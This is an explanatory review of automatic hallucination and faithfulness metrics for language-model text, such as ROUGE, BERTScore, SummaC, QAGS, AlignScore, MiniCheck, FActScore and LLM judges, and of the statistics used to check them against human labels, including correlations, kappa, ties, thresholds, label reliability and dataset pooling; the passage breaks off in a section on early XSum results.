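# How well automatic hallucination metrics agree with expert human judgement, and why agreement is often weak

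## What the metrics score and what people are asked to judge

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write things that are false or that the document they are working from does not support. Finding hallucinations by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic metrics that score how well a generated text agrees with a document or with the facts. Developers use the scores to compare models and filter out bad outputs. The scores are useful only if they agree with what a careful human reader would conclude, which researchers usually check by having people label the same texts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, observe that metrics agree with human labels to varying degrees. Part of the reason is that a metric often measures something other than what the annotators judged.

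A small invented example makes the gap visible. Suppose a model has to summarise this news item:

> The library on Mill Street reopened on Monday. Builders had spent two years repairing the roof. The mayor cut the ribbon.

A model summarizes a news item as "The library reopened on Monday after three years of work." A journalist summarizes the same item as "The library reopened on Monday after two years of work." The news item is the source, the document from which the model generated its text. The journalist's sentence is a reference, a human-written summary used for comparison.

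A sentence is faithful if it agrees with the source, and factually correct if it is true. If the newspaper made a mistake and the repairs really took three years, the model's sentence would be correct but unfaithful. "Three years" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. If the model had added that the library dates from 1911, that would be an extrinsic hallucination, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it, though it may well be true.

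The table shows the score each kind of metric would tend to give the model's sentence. These are rough expectations based on how the metrics work, not measurements.

| Kind of metric | Compares the summary with | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Reference | High (9 of 10 words match) |
| Embedding similarity | Reference | High |
| Entailment | Source | Low |
| Question answering | Source | Middling to high |
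| Trained consistency model | Source | Low |
| Claim splitting | Source or encyclopedia | 2 of 3 claims supported |
| LLM judge | Source | "Inconsistent", or a reduced mark out of 5 |
| Human, asked yes or no | Source | Not faithful |

Definitions vary more than the example suggests. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count as hallucination any span of a summary that the document does not support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document, even without contradicting it. One of their examples is a summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use "intrinsic" only for contradictions. Cossio (2025), in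 *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, applies "extrinsic" to text that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality, so a true addition would not qualify.

Researchers also disagree about whether a text may add true information that its source lacks. One summary in the Maynez study correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues find such additions acceptable if they make a better summary. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of labelled datasets for testing metrics, requires all the factual information in a text to be consistent with its source, regardless of the outside world, on the grounds that what counts as true "in the real world" depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever is judging.

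### How each kind of metric arrives at a score

The oldest metrics count shared words. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined a family of scores that compare a summary with one or more references. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and ROUGE-N is a recall score:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\text{reference n-grams that also occur in the summary}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

For the library sentence, ROUGE-1 is 9/10 and ROUGE-2 is 7/9. A faithful paraphrase, "After renovations lasting two years, readers can use the library again", gets only 5/10 and 2/9. Another variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It is slightly more sensitive to word order, but Lin's example "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman". None of this is a defect for Lin's purpose, which was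 to measure how much of the reference's content a summary covers, but the formula does not use the source.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matching with similarity of meaning. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, its embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. The metric then matches every token in one text to the most similar token in the other, with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the measure of similarity. Precision is the average over the m tokens of the generated text:

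$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i \cos(x_i,\hat{x}_j)$$

Here the x̂ are the vectors of the generated text and the x are those of the reference. Recall is the same average taken over the reference's tokens, and the usual score, F1, is 2PR/(P+R). This method credits "consumers prefer imported cars" as a paraphrase of "people like foreign cars". But words that are close in meaning, such as "two" and "three", can still state different facts. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out this weakness for embedding metrics in general in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*.

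Entailment metrics turn to the source. They borrow a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The obvious method is to feed in the whole document as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, show how this can go wrong. In their example a summary has three sentences, the last of them unsupported, and the model still gives a probability of 0.91 that the document entails it. These models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, so SummaC works with single sentences too:

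1. Split the source and the summary into sentences, and run the model on every pair.
2. For each summary sentence, keep the highest entailment probability that any source sentence gives it. In the example these are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04.
3. Average them, which gives 0.67.

The arithmetic is the same as in BERTScore precision, with sentences in place of tokens. A second version of SummaC replaces step 2 with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of probabilities for each summary sentence, because one bad prediction can easily distort a single maximum.

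In the library example, the reopening and the two years of repairs are in different source sentences. No single sentence entails even the journalist's correct summary, so a metric that checks the summary against one source sentence at a time would tend to mark it down as well.

Question-answering metrics assume that a faithful summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced one such metric, QAGS. It picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, generates questions to which those phrases are the answers, and keeps the 20 most probable questions. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who scored their first try of the season. The answer from the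 summary is Kevin Sinfield and the answer from the source is Joel Moon, so the pair scores badly. The final score is the average over all questions.

The score depends on how the metric compares answers. QAGS counts shared words, so "three years" against "two years" still earns half a point for "years". With three questions about the library summary (what reopened, when, after how long), the summary would score about 0.83. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to dialogue and uses an inference model to compare answers instead. A contradiction scores 0, which would lower the library summary's score to 0.67. A question that the source cannot answer also scores 0. Q² discards questions containing "I", "you", "my" or "your", because chat is full of opinions and small talk that no source could confirm.

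Entailment and question-answering metrics both reward copying. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always entails its own first sentence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that QAGS reaches its maximum when the summary is identical to the source. These scores are therefore inherently linked to extractiveness, the share of a text that repeats its source word for word. Extractiveness varies a lot between kinds of summary. Extractive summaries select sentences from the source, while abstractive ones reword it, and rewording creates most of the opportunities for error.

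*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a model to predict whether one text is aligned with another, meaning that all the information in the first text is present in the second and does not contradict it. The model was trained on 4.7 million examples converted from seven existing tasks, such as fact verification and paraphrase detection. To score a summary, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, takes each summary sentence's highest score against any chunk, and averages these scores. The larger chunks deal with the library problem because both facts now fall inside one chunk.

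*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a small model on synthetic errors. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only together, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Rewriting the document without one of them produces a text that probably no longer supports the claim. After training on such pairs of documents and claims, the model scores each sentence of a new text against the source, and by default a sentence scoring above 0.5 counts as supported. MiniCheck does not distinguish contradicted content from content that is merely unsupported.

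MiniCheck gives the example of a sentence reporting that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagrees with the airlines about labour but agrees with them about weather, so three of the sentence's four facts are supported and one is not. MiniCheck labels the sentence "unsupported" under the conjunctive rule, which counts a text as faithful only if every part of it is supported.

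Claim-splitting metrics would give the same sentence 3 out of 4. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) break a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and report the percentage that a chosen knowledge source supports. They note that the conjunctive rule gives a biography zero whether two thirds or a tenth of its facts are right. FActScore and its open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), assume that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally, and that the knowledge source does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions tolerably well. A patient's record might not, because a wrong dose and a wrong appointment time would lower the score equally. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

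The newest family is the LLM judge, a large language model that receives the source, the text and an instruction to assess it. Ramprasad and Wallace have GPT-4o-mini score the consistency of summaries directly. Malin and colleagues describe other judges that choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral, or give a mark from 1 to 5. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses G-Eval, a common template, to grade informativeness, coherence and humanness in dialogue. As the paper describes it, the model first writes its own evaluation steps, which are added to the prompt with the criteria, and then gives a mark from 1 to 5. This flexibility is convenient, but it leaves an LLM judge with no fixed definition of hallucination beyond the wording of its prompt.

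Some detectors use a model's internal states or its uncertainty to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, without comparing its text with any source.

### Who labels the texts, and how

Human labels depend on just as many design choices, including who does the labelling. Crowd workers are the cheapest annotators. Wang and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one dollar per summary, and collected three sets of labels for each. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators and put them through two pilot studies. Min and colleagues hired freelancers at 15 to 25 dollars an hour, and in the Q² study three of the authors did the labelling. For clinical notes and other specialist texts, researchers may recruit domain experts such as physicians. "Expert" can also refer to someone who knows how summarisers fail, which is a different qualification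 from knowing medicine. Laban and colleagues expect better labels in one dataset because its annotators were language-processing researchers with that knowledge.

Annotators may label anything from a few words to a whole text. Maynez and colleagues had annotators highlight the unfaithful spans and mark each as intrinsic or extrinsic. Wang and colleagues showed annotators the summary one sentence at a time, next to the full article, and asked for a yes or no. In the FActScore study, one group of people corrected a machine-made list of atomic facts, and another group labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. In SummEval, a widely used set of labelled news summaries, annotators scored the consistency of each whole summary from 1 to 5. Some datasets also include labels for the type of error, such as FRANK, which has seven types.

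Annotation instructions can make a label cover more than factual consistency. Wang and colleagues told their workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so some of the "inconsistent" labels may record bad grammar. They also changed the source text for summaries from XSum, a dataset that uses the opening sentence of each news article as the reference summary and the rest as the source. People's first names, for example, often appear only in the opening sentence. Wang and colleagues restored that sentence to the article before anyone judged the summaries. Maynez and colleagues also used XSum but treated information missing from the rest of the article as hallucinated, so a correct first name could count as a hallucination in their study but not in Wang and colleagues'.

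Judging factual correctness is a separate task from judging faithfulness. After collecting the faithfulness labels, Maynez and colleagues gave annotators the summaries that contained hallucinations and asked whether they were true. This time, the annotators could use Wikipedia and Google Search.

Finally, papers differ in how they combine several annotators' judgements into one score or label. If most annotators reject one sentence of a three-sentence summary, Wang and colleagues give the summary 0.67, because they take the majority vote on each sentence and then average. *TRUE* reuses the same votes but applies the conjunctive rule, which makes the whole summary inconsistent. For SummEval, *TRUE* accepts a summary as consistent only if all three expert annotators gave it 5, so a single 4 makes it inconsistent. By contrast, Maynez and colleagues report a summary as hallucinated only if all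 three annotators marked the same word.

These rules affect how closely metrics agree with human labels. SummaC's averaged score and Wang's averaged label move together as errors accumulate. Under the conjunctive rule, the metric's score and the human label diverge, especially in longer texts. If one sentence in ten is false, the average score is still about 0.9, but the human label is "inconsistent".

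### The steps of a validation study

A validation study, or meta-evaluation, compares a metric's scores with human judgements, starting with a choice of texts. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random and labelled five summaries of each. Honovich and colleagues went through the responses of two dialogue systems until they had 150 inconsistent ones from each, then collected as many consistent ones. They skipped small talk and, among the inconsistent responses, chose challenging ones that read clearly. Random sampling shows how a metric would do on ordinary output. The second method guarantees enough errors to study, but no real system produces that mix of consistent and inconsistent responses.

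Annotators then label the texts, usually with some overlap so that researchers can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people give the same label to the same item. The researchers reduce the labels to one per text and run the metric on the same texts. Most metrics return a number on a continuous scale, so if the human label is yes or no, researchers must either pick a threshold or use a measure that doesn't need one. The Q² study used a threshold of 0.5 for illustration and called the choice arbitrary. Laban and colleagues tune the threshold for each metric on a separate part of the data. *TRUE* reports the area under the ROC curve, which needs no threshold and is the chance that the metric scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one.

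The last choice is what to count as a data point. At the instance level, each text is one point, and the coefficient describes how well the metric agrees with human scores on single texts. At the system level, researchers average the scores for each summarisation system and compare the averages. Lin validated ROUGE this way. One of the tests used 12 systems with 149 summaries each, so the correlation was based on 12 points, and the human scores measured coverage of content, not faithfulness. Honovich and colleagues had only two dialogue systems to compare, so they simulated more by resampling their labelled responses, fixing the share of inconsistent ones at between 5% and 25%. *TRUE* objects to relying on system-level figures because errors on single texts can cancel out in an average. A developer choosing between two models may not mind that, but one who wants to block individual false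 answers needs the instance-level figure.

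## How agreement is calculated and what limits it

A validation study usually reports a single figure for how well a metric agrees with human labels. This may be a correlation, a kappa or a balanced accuracy, which are on different scales. For instance, when half the texts contain errors, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.8. The figure also depends on factors such as how noisy the labels are and how many systems the researchers compared, so it can overstate or understate how good the metric is.

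### Measures for graded scores

Correlation coefficients suit human scores with several possible values, such as marks from 1 to 5. Let x_i be the metric's score for text i, y_i the human score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages. Pearson's r is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's r measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together, relative to how much each varies. It reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line, but it can be any such line, so a judge that always scores one point lower than the annotators still gets a 1. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of LLM judges, uses r as a first step and then measures agreement with Cohen's kappa.

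Spearman's ρ replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Texts with equal scores share the average of their ranks. The coefficient is 1 whenever the metric puts the texts in the same order as the annotators, even if the relationship between the scores is curved.

Kendall's τ compares the texts two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the annotators put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. T_x counts the pairs with equal scores from the metric only, and T_y the pairs with equal scores from the annotators only. The most common version is

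$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

When there are no ties, Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the metric and the annotators rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.6 then means that they agree on 80% of pairs and disagree on 20%.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of machine translation metrics, uses invented scores to show how the coefficients differ. Pearson correlation is higher for a metric whose scores are noisy but follow a straight line overall, while Kendall correlation is higher for one whose scores follow a curve but get the order exactly right. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. With one extreme point added, the noisy metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 but a Kendall correlation of only 0.82.

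### Measures for yes-or-no labels

If annotators only label texts as faithful or unfaithful, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts that the metric and the annotators label the same way. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists it as one way to validate LLM judges and notes that other studies report precision (the share of flagged texts that contain errors) and recall (the share of texts with errors that the judge flags). Percentage agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If annotators label 95% of the texts faithful, a metric that labels every text faithful agrees with them 95% of the time.

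Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their overall rates of "faithful" and "unfaithful" but assigned the labels at random. The program that approves everything gets a kappa of 0.

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of text:

$$\text{BA}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of unfaithful texts flagged}+\text{share of faithful texts passed}\right)$$

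Balanced accuracy rewards a detector equally for its performance on each kind, however many texts of that kind the dataset contains. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does the same for scores without a threshold:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{faithful}}>s_{\text{unfaithful}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{faithful}}=s_{\text{unfaithful}})$$

Here, s is the metric's score for a randomly chosen text of each kind. AUC depends only on how the scores order the texts, so a metric can have a perfect AUC and still need a new threshold for every dataset.

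### Rare errors and incompatible units

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful texts and passes 90% of faithful ones. Among 1,000 texts, half of them unfaithful, it correctly flags 400, wrongly flags 50 and correctly passes 450, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The detector flags 45% of all texts, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

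If only 50 of the 1,000 texts are unfaithful, the same detector correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95. Observed agreement rises to 0.895, but chance agreement rises to 0.8285, because both the detector and the annotators call most texts faithful. Kappa falls to 0.0665/0.1715 = 0.39.

| Measure for the same detector | Half the texts unfaithful | 5% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 89.5% |
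| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AUC of its yes-or-no output | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Pearson, Spearman or Kendall (τ_b) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 30% |

If six research groups each reported one cell of this table, a reader might conclude that they had tested six detectors of very different quality. Converting one measure to another requires at least the share of unfaithful texts and the detector's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, which papers do not always report. Balanced accuracy is convenient for comparing detectors across datasets because it stays the same when the mix of texts changes. But it does not show that 70% of the alarms in the second case are false, which would matter a lot to someone who has to check each one.

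*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates how developers first validated well-known metrics, from BLEU in 2002 to GPTScore in 2024. Most developers reported good correlations with human judgement, but they used different tasks, datasets, coefficients and levels of analysis, so their figures do not show which metric is better. Some validations were also very small. Oliva and colleagues criticise the initial validation of RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, for relying on two annotators.

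Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) describe similar inconsistency in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*. Of the 15 recent benchmarks they list, ten use correlation and five use classification or ranking. Most of the widely used benchmarks draw on news articles. Definitions of "consistency" also differ, so two coefficients for it may not describe agreement about the same thing, even if they use the same scale.

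### Ties and thresholds

Human labels for hallucination usually have few values, which creates many ties. With yes-or-no labels and an even split, about half of all pairs of texts are tied. A metric that scores every faithful text above every unfaithful one has an AUC of 1. But if it never gives two texts the same score, its τ_b in a large sample is only 0.71, because it doesn't reproduce the annotators' ties. If only 5% of the texts are unfaithful, its τ_b drops to 0.31, while its AUC is still 1.

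Deutsch, Foster and Freitag give an example with six texts that humans scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets a single pair in the wrong order. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and misses all six ties. Their τ_b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77, and some other versions of Kendall's coefficient are higher for the metric that misses the ties. Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy, which counts a correctly predicted tie as a success and gives the two metrics 0.93 and 0.60. This would penalise metrics with continuous scores because they almost never produce ties, so the researchers add a calibration step that introduces ties into those scores.

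Ties can also remove data from a study. If the annotators give all the summaries of an article the same label, or the metric gives them all the same score, the correlation for that article is undefined and researchers leave it out of the average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag showed that a metric's developers could exploit this. Rounding one metric's scores into a few broad buckets made some of the difficult groups of outputs drop out, and the average correlation rose considerably.

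Measured agreement also depends on how a metric's threshold is chosen. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine labelled datasets and reported balanced accuracy because the numbers of consistent and inconsistent summaries were unequal. They tested each metric with a threshold tuned for each dataset, and also with a single threshold for all of them. With tuned thresholds, the trained version of SummaC had the highest balanced accuracy, 70.3%, on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories (CNN/DM) written by fine-tuned models such as BART and T5. Its score on these summaries fell to 61.0% with a single threshold, the lowest of the five metrics that did not use ChatGPT.

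The single-threshold results have margins of error of roughly four percentage points, so some of the reordering may be due to chance. But the threshold for every metric was higher, on average, for CNN/DM than for XSum, whose summaries reword their sources more. A developer who applies a published threshold to a new kind of text may therefore not get the published accuracy.

### Instance level, system level and small samples

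Suppose N systems each summarise the same M documents. Let x_ij be the metric's score for system i's summary of document j, and y_ij the human score. In symbols, the system-level correlation is

$$r_{\text{sys}}=\text{Corr}\left(\left\{\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\;\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j y_{ij}\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Corr can be any of the three correlation coefficients. For an instance-level correlation, researchers can put all N × M texts into one calculation, or compare the summaries of each document separately and average the results:

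$$r_{\text{sum}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{Corr}\left(\{(x_{ij},y_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Dai and colleagues recommend this last version for choosing the best of several summaries, and classification measures for catching bad ones.

System-level correlations tend to be higher because averaging removes noise, but they rest on few data points. Suppose a study of five systems finds r = 0.8. The standard method for a 95% confidence interval, the Fisher transformation, works like this:

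1. Convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal: arctanh(0.8) = 1.10.
2. Go 1.96/√(n − 3) in each direction. With n = 5 that is 1.39, which gives −0.29 and 2.48.
3. Convert back with tanh, which gives an interval from about −0.28 to 0.99.

So the result is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to almost perfect agreement. With 16 systems, the interval would still run from 0.50 to 0.93. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), for example, compared an LLM judge with human ratings of five models. The judge's coherence scores had correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 with two of the human criteria, but neither was statistically significant.

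Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how trustworthy such intervals are. The Fisher method assumes normally distributed scores, which their summarisation data did not have. They compared it with resampling, which draws systems and documents at random with replacement, recalculates the correlation, repeats this many times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of results. For each method, they calculated an interval from half the systems and documents and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. At the system level, Fisher intervals did so 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the dataset, and resampled intervals 82% to 98%. The interval of −0.28 to 0.99 may therefore be too narrow.

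The resampled intervals for published metrics were wide. For ROUGE-2, the interval for the system-level Kendall correlation ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on a dataset with 58 systems, and from −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval, which has 16. According to Deutsch, Dror and Roth, ROUGE-2 could therefore rank between 9% and 54% of SummEval system pairs differently from the annotators. The human scores in this study measured qualities such as relevance rather than faithfulness, but SummEval's consistency labels cover the same 16 systems, so hallucination metrics validated on them at the system level also have only 16 data points.

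A metric's agreement with human judgement can also look stronger when the systems being compared differ widely in quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested metrics on pairs of systems with similar metric scores. Over all pairs in SummEval, BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with human judgement. Over the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScore results, the correlation was 0.42. For ROUGE-1, the paper used pairs less than half a point apart, because half a point was the average improvement reported in recent papers. The correlation for these pairs was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on a second dataset.

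This effect, called range restriction, lowers coefficients when the compared items are similar, because the noise stays the same while the real differences shrink. The estimates for close pairs are uncertain, since 20% of SummEval's pairs is only 24 pairs. Still, developers mostly compare systems of similar quality, so the lower figures are more relevant to them. The 2022 study also describes an easy way to improve precision. Annotators had judged summaries of only 100 documents, but a metric can score summaries of all 11,490 in the CNN/DM test set. Averaging the metric's scores over the full set narrowed the confidence intervals by 51% on SummEval and 16% on the second dataset.

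### Pooling different datasets

Combining datasets increases the number of texts but can create a correlation that has nothing to do with detecting errors. In the FRANK benchmark, 43% of the CNN/DM summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contain factual errors. If a study pooled equal numbers of each, a metric that scored every CNN/DM summary 0 and every XSum summary 1, with higher scores meaning "more likely to be wrong", would correlate with the human error labels even though its scores depend only on the dataset.

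The covariance between the metric and the error labels is 0.25 × (0.92 − 0.43) = 0.1225. The standard deviation of the metric is 0.5. Overall 67.5% of summaries contain errors, so the standard deviation of the labels is √(0.675 × 0.325) = 0.468. This gives

$$r=\frac{0.1225}{0.5\times 0.468}\approx 0.52$$

The hypothetical metric correlates fairly well with human judgement across the two datasets combined because its scores depend on which dataset a summary comes from. Within either dataset, its scores don't separate good summaries from bad ones. A real metric could have a similar flaw by accident, for example if its scores depended on how much a summary copies from its source.

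Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) saw signs of this in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They plotted metric scores against human judgements, then fitted one line to all the summaries and a separate line to each combination of system and dataset. For two metrics, the overall line was much steeper than the separate ones. For FEQA, a question-answering metric, the separate lines were almost flat.

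Their remedy is partial correlation, which measures the association that remains after accounting for another variable. If that variable is group membership, the calculation subtracts each group's average before correlating:

$$x'_i=x_i-\bar{x}_{g(i)},\qquad y'_i=y_i-\bar{y}_{g(i)},\qquad r_{\text{partial}}=\text{Corr}(x',y')$$

Here g(i) is the group that text i belongs to. In the invented example every x′ is 0, so no association remains. For a continuous variable such as length, researchers fit a regression line and subtract the predicted values instead. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, controlled for solution length and found that the correlation between word-overlap metrics and human grades weakened but did not disappear.

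Pagnoni and colleagues controlled for both dataset and system. This makes the test demanding because it excludes how well a metric reflects differences in error rates between systems. A developer who wants to rank systems may care about those differences, so a metric with a low partial correlation may still be useful for ranking.

### Unreliable labels

Even a very good metric cannot agree closely with labels that are partly random. The reliability of a set of labels is the correlation one would expect between them and a second set collected in the same way. A metric can be unreliable too, for example if an LLM judge gives the same text different marks on different runs. If the errors in the two sets of scores are random and independent, then

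$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_{\text{labels}}\times R_{\text{metric}}}$$

Imperfect reliability in the labels or the metric lowers the observed correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. For example, if the true correlation is 0.8, the labels have a reliability of 0.6 and the metric has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.59.

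More annotators would help. If one annotator has reliability R₁, the average of k comparable annotators has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

In the example, three annotators with a reliability of 0.33 each have a combined reliability of 0.6. Nine such annotators would have one of 0.82, and the observed correlation would rise from 0.59 to 0.69 without any change to the metric.

Setting the true correlation and the metric's reliability to 1 gives the highest correlation that a perfect metric can be expected to reach. With label reliability of 0.6, this ceiling is √0.6, or about 0.77. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to estimate the ceiling when some items have more ratings or more disagreement than others, and recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. In one test, a model that predicts speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings, and the ceiling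 was 0.95. For recordings with sudden bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Noisy ratings therefore explained part of the drop, but the model also had room to improve. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a similar limit, which rises with the number of votes per item.

These corrections only account for random noise. If all the annotators overlook the same subtle error, their labels will look reliable but be wrong. Labels will also look more reliable than they are if the annotators influence one another. For example, SummEval's experts could see each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones.

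Two groups of annotators can also each be reliable and still disagree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with SummEval's three experts and five crowd workers, who had all rated the same 1,600 summaries. For consistency ratings, the judge's correlation was 0.605 with the experts and 0.025 with the crowd. Both groups' average ratings were highly reliable (0.96 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd), so correcting for noise would raise the crowd correlation only to about 0.03.

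The experts' average ratings had a correlation of just 0.006 with the crowd's, so a weak judge does not explain the gap. The crowd's ratings varied noticeably with the article being summarised but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan could not identify the cause because the groups differed in both expertise and rating procedure. Still, the result shows that a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing whose labels the study used.

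### Human agreement as a yardstick

Papers often describe coefficients in words, and a popular convention comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch. Under it, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The boundaries are arbitrary, and papers apply the labels differently. Pagnoni and colleagues, for example, describe a kappa of 0.39 as moderate. The labels also don't account for how common errors are. In the rare-error example, the same detector has "substantial" agreement with annotators on one set of texts and only "fair" agreement on the other.

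A better benchmark is how well people agree with each other on the same texts, measured with the same coefficient. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the LLM judge agreed with human annotators nearly as well (kappa = 0.71) as they agreed with each other (0.76). *Judge's Verdict* calls a judge "human-like" if its average kappa with annotators is within one standard deviation of the average between annotators, which was 0.801. The judges that qualified had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816.

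Some of those judges scored above the human average, which is possible because human agreement is not a strict ceiling. Both annotators in a pair may make random errors, whereas a perfect metric makes none. Two annotators with a reliability of 0.33 each would correlate at 0.33 with each other. A perfect metric would correlate at √0.33, or 0.58, with either of them, and at 0.77 with the average of three such annotators.

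The gap between a single rater's correlation with the group average and the highest possible correlation grows with the number of annotators. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings from 80 people. A single rater's correlation with the group average was 0.62, while the theoretical maximum was about 0.99. An automatic scorer could therefore beat a typical rater by a wide margin and still fall far short of the maximum.

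Researchers make an unfair comparison when they test a judge against the pooled label of several people but test people against each other one at a time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by holding out each annotator in turn and comparing that person with the median of the rest. The paper applies the method to LLM judges of code summaries, commit messages (short descriptions of changes to code) and code readability. Overall, the best judge from each original study agreed with the pooled labels less well than a held-out human did.

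When researchers select the texts that annotators disagreed about most, they lower the human scores by design, because they select for human disagreement and not for the judge's mistakes. The judges sometimes appeared to outperform people on these texts. To measure the effect of this selection, He and colleagues put a held-out human annotator in the judge's place on the disputed code summaries. In ratings of how adequately a summary covered the code, that annotator showed the same apparent advantage over the other annotators as GPT-4-turbo.

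## Comparisons on human-annotated summaries

The idea that hallucination metrics agree only weakly with people comes largely from 2020–2023 studies of news summaries. The systems that wrote those summaries are now obsolete, and so are many of the metrics. The studies also contradicted each other about which metrics work. Much of this contradiction came from differences in how researchers implemented each metric, which summaries they used and how they measured agreement with people.

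### Early results on XSum

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues compared several metrics with their own labels for 2,500 one-sentence XSum summaries. Journalists had written 500 of them as references, and the rest came from four systems: a recurrent network, a convolutional network and two small transformers, only one of which was pretrained on general text. For each system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated.

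The researchers built their entailment metric by fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model, on pairs of sentences. They then used it to score each summary against the whole article. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the human labels.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
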